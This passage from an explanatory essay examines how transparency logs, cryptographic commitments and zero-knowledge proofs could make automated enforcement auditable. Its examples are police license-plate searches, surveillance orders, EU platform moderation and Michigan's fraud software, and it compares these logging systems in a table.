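The department also has to choose how often to change the value used to encode plates. A new value for each entry gives the same car a different code every time, so readers can't see repeated searches for it. A single secret key for the whole log gives each car the same code throughout, but anyone who stole the key could recover every plate in seconds. An ombudsman could hold the key and assign the codes. A driver who proved that a car was hers could then get its code from the ombudsman and look up the searches without approaching a police officer she feared.

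Commitments also reduce the harm that a permanent log can do to someone falsely accused. Suppose an agency logs a commitment to a fraud finding and the claimant wins her appeal. The agency can destroy the record and the random value, leaving a number in the log that nobody can connect to her. The rest of the log still passes its checks. The agency should first record the reversal separately so that it doesn't also destroy the evidence of its mistake.

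### Proving that the enforcer followed its rule

Kroll and colleagues want agencies to commit to the software that contains the rule, the facts of the case and the decision. A zero-knowledge proof can then show, without revealing hidden data, that the committed rule gives the committed decision when applied to the committed facts. If the rule refuses a benefit to anyone who earns more than €1,200 a month, and the agency recorded that a claimant earned €1,350, the proof shows that the agency applied the rule correctly to that figure, but not that the claimant actually earned it.

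An agency that publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule in advance can't change the rule later to target someone it dislikes. Using the same commitment in every case also shows that everyone faced the same rule. If a claimant sues, a court can order the agency to open the commitments.

Frankle and colleagues built a version for American surveillance orders, which work as follows:

1. A judge approves an order and posts a commitment to it on a public log.
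2. The police ask a technology company for the data. They post a commitment to their request, with a proof that it matches the judge's order.
3. The company checks that the request is on the log, hands over the data, and posts a proof that the data match the order.

In 2016, the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. If judges published a cryptographic commitment to each order they issued, a forged order would have no matching commitment. The police can also prove that their request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without revealing which one, so that criminals can't work out which court is investigating them.

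Each proof in the prototype was 287 bytes. Generating one took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and checking one took less than half a second. This is fast enough for court orders, but platforms send Europe's database about 21 million statements a day. At three seconds per proof, generating one for every statement would require about 730 of the researchers' 16-core computers running nonstop. The prototype's proofs also did little more than compare hidden identifiers. Proving that a large AI model produced a particular score takes far more computation.

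A less demanding use of commitments is to stop the enforcer from choosing which cases an auditor sees. Kroll and colleagues addressed a similar problem in the lottery for 50,000 American residence visas a year. Its software drew random numbers that nobody could reproduce, so officials couldn't prove that they hadn't rerun it until their favourites won. The researchers proposed that the government commit to the program and the applications before obtaining a random starting number from a source it didn't control. Anyone checking the lottery could use that number to repeat the draw exactly.

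The same order of events would suit an audit of a platform:

1. The platform commits to each of the month's entries and publishes the commitments in a numbered list.
2. A public body draws a random number, perhaps with lottery balls.
3. A published program uses that number to select 400 entries.
4. The platform opens those entries for the auditor and supplies the posts. The auditor counts any entry that the platform can't open as an error.

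The platform would have sealed its reasons before it knew which ones the auditor would read. The auditor could estimate the error rate without publishing anyone's post.

### Correct proofs of wrong decisions

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a system followed its rule, even when the rule produces a terrible decision. Michigan's software followed its rule when it accused Martin of fraud, so a proof of that decision would have been valid. But the rule was faulty because it treated two ways of reporting the same pay as evidence of dishonesty. The proof might even have made the accusation look more reliable.

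The entries in a log can also be wrong, as they can in any sealed record. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't ensure that a log matches real events.

Discrimination is harder to rule out. Kroll and colleagues point out that an agency could prove a score would stay the same if the person's gender were reversed. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from society and not from the code. A fraud detector that never sees a claimant's sex would pass the reversal test, but it could still flag mostly women if it raised the risk score for part-time work. Kroll and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they say policymakers must first define fairness and people should also review it after decisions are made. So the two sides disagree more about how much to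 rely on the proofs than about what the proofs can do.

### What European privacy law says about these records

On 17 September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, adopted the final version of its guidelines on how that law fits with the DSA. The guidelines cover reports from the public, notices to users and complaints. They have no section on Article 24(5) of the DSA, the rule behind the public database, so they offer no specific guidance on adding a pseudonym or a link to each entry.

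The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, but other laws can authorise them if they include safeguards. When the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) consulted on its draft guidelines, some respondents objected to how they applied this restriction to automated removals. In the final version, the board recognises content moderation as a substantial public interest and accepts that the Digital Services Act (DSA) provides safeguards, according to its report on the consultation (EDPB, 2026). One safeguard is that platforms can't leave complaints entirely to algorithms, according to *EDPB issues Guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), a summary of the draft by the law firm Morais Leitão. A log should therefore record human involvement in the appeal as well as in the original decision.

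The guidelines also affect what a log might include about people who report content. According to the final version, platforms may need to identify these people to prevent misuse, but academic and civil-society groups had warned that this could deter reporting. Lumen's notices include their senders' names, which let Urban and colleagues spot one unusually prolific sender. Giving each reporter a stable pseudonym would reveal the same pattern with less risk of retaliation.

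RPC's *EDPB clarifies interplay between the Digital Services Act and the GDPR* (2025), another law firm's summary of the draft, stresses that transparency logs containing personal data must still comply with the GDPR's principles. One of these is to use no more personal data than the purpose requires. This favours replacing names with codes, and restricting access to a log rather than publishing it, wherever doing so would expose the same errors. The board will deal separately with Article 40 of the DSA, which governs researchers' access to platforms' data.

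### Who refuses an unlogged action

In Frankle and colleagues' system, the technology company refuses to hand over data unless the request is on the log, so the system doesn't rely on the police to log every request voluntarily. If the police and the company agree to log nothing, the researchers expect a judge to check for the missing records when prosecutors use the data in court. That check doesn't cover data that never reach a courtroom.

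Flock could apply a similar rule because it runs the searches and the police need its software. It could withhold results until the full entry was in a log that neither Flock nor the police department could edit. A platform, however, runs its own suspension software, so it could remove such a check at any time.

For suspensions, users could provide the second record. Suppose a platform has to give each suspended user a log entry number, but leaves 1 percent of the entries out of the log. If 360 users look up their entries (about the number of cases Repro Uncensored documented in EU countries in 2026), the chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰, or 97 percent. If the platform omits only 0.1 percent of entries, the chance falls to 30 percent. Both calculations assume that the platform can't predict who will check.

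Platforms should face a consequence when a log entry is missing. Appeals Centre Europe already rules for users by default when platforms don't send the disputed content, and it could do the same when a suspension has no entry. Its decisions aren't binding, so platforms could ignore them unless the law required unlogged suspensions to be lifted.

### Paid monitors, alerts and a duty to respond

Large logs need paid reviewers. If judging a case takes 15 minutes, a monthly sample of 400 takes 100 hours, which is less than one full-time job. Sampling 400 cases in each of the 24 official EU languages would take 2,400 hours a month, or the work of about 15 full-time reviewers, far fewer than TikTok's moderation staff for the region.

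How monitors are paid could distort their findings. A monitor chosen and paid by the platform may lose the contract by finding too many errors, while one who earns a fee for each error has a reason to exaggerate. A regulator could avoid both problems by collecting a levy from platforms and assigning the monitors itself. The public should still be able to read the log, because official audits in Indonesia may have made villagers less attentive.

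Alerts matter most for actions people can't otherwise see. Judge Smith observed that targets of secret surveillance orders can't appeal because they don't know about them. Companies usually find it cheaper to cooperate than to object, and the police avoid appeals that might create an unwelcome precedent. As a result, higher courts give judges almost no guidance on these orders. The same could happen with fraud flags and hidden reductions in a post's reach.

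An alert should include the entry number, the reason and a way to object. It can be delayed until an investigation is over. It also has to be rare enough that people read it, unlike Cloudflare's noisy certificate alerts. Some alerts could be dangerous. If a violent husband owns the family car, he might learn from an alert about a police search that his wife has asked for help.

Whoever receives a complaint should have a deadline for answering it, and someone else should review any refusal. The duty to correct a fault should extend to everyone it affected. Neither New York's correction of its parking tickets nor Chicago's review of its camera tickets automatically repaid the drivers. A platform that logged the fields in the model entry could find every suspension in which version 3.1 relied on a shared hotel network and reopen them all without waiting for appeals.

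### The systems compared

Certificate logs are under the strongest pressure to be complete, and mistakes are easiest to correct on Wikipedia. In most of the other systems, correction depends on the affected person finding out and objecting.

| System | Can a reader judge an entry? | Can a reader detect a missing entry? | Who tells the affected person? | Who has to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
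| Certificate logs | Yes, if the reader owns the name | Partly; major browsers reject unlogged certificates | Alert services, if switched on | The certificate authority, or browsers may stop trusting it |
| EU moderation database | No | Only by comparing totals with the platforms' own reports | The platform | The platform, if the user appeals |
| Lumen | Often, if the page is still online | No | The host, in some cases | The host, after a counter-notice |
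| Wikipedia | Yes | Usually, from the page's history | The page's history | Nobody, but almost anyone can undo a revert |
| Open Reddit logs | Yes | No | Often nobody | Nobody |
| Community Notes | Yes | Partly, from the status histories | The note itself, once visible | Nobody, but raters can change the result |
| Flock logs with plates and reasons | Sometimes | Partly, from other agencies' logs | Nobody | Nobody outside the police |
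| Flock network logs since December 2025 | Rarely | With more difficulty | Nobody | Nobody outside the police |
| US federal court dockets | Usually, unless sealed | Often, from gaps in the numbering | The court or the other side | A higher court, if someone appeals |
| Parking tickets in New York and Chicago | Often, with a map or schedule | No | The ticket | A judge or hearing officer, if the driver objects |
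| Michigan's fraud software | No public entries | No | The agency, but it never notified many people | The agency, if the claimant objected within 30 days |
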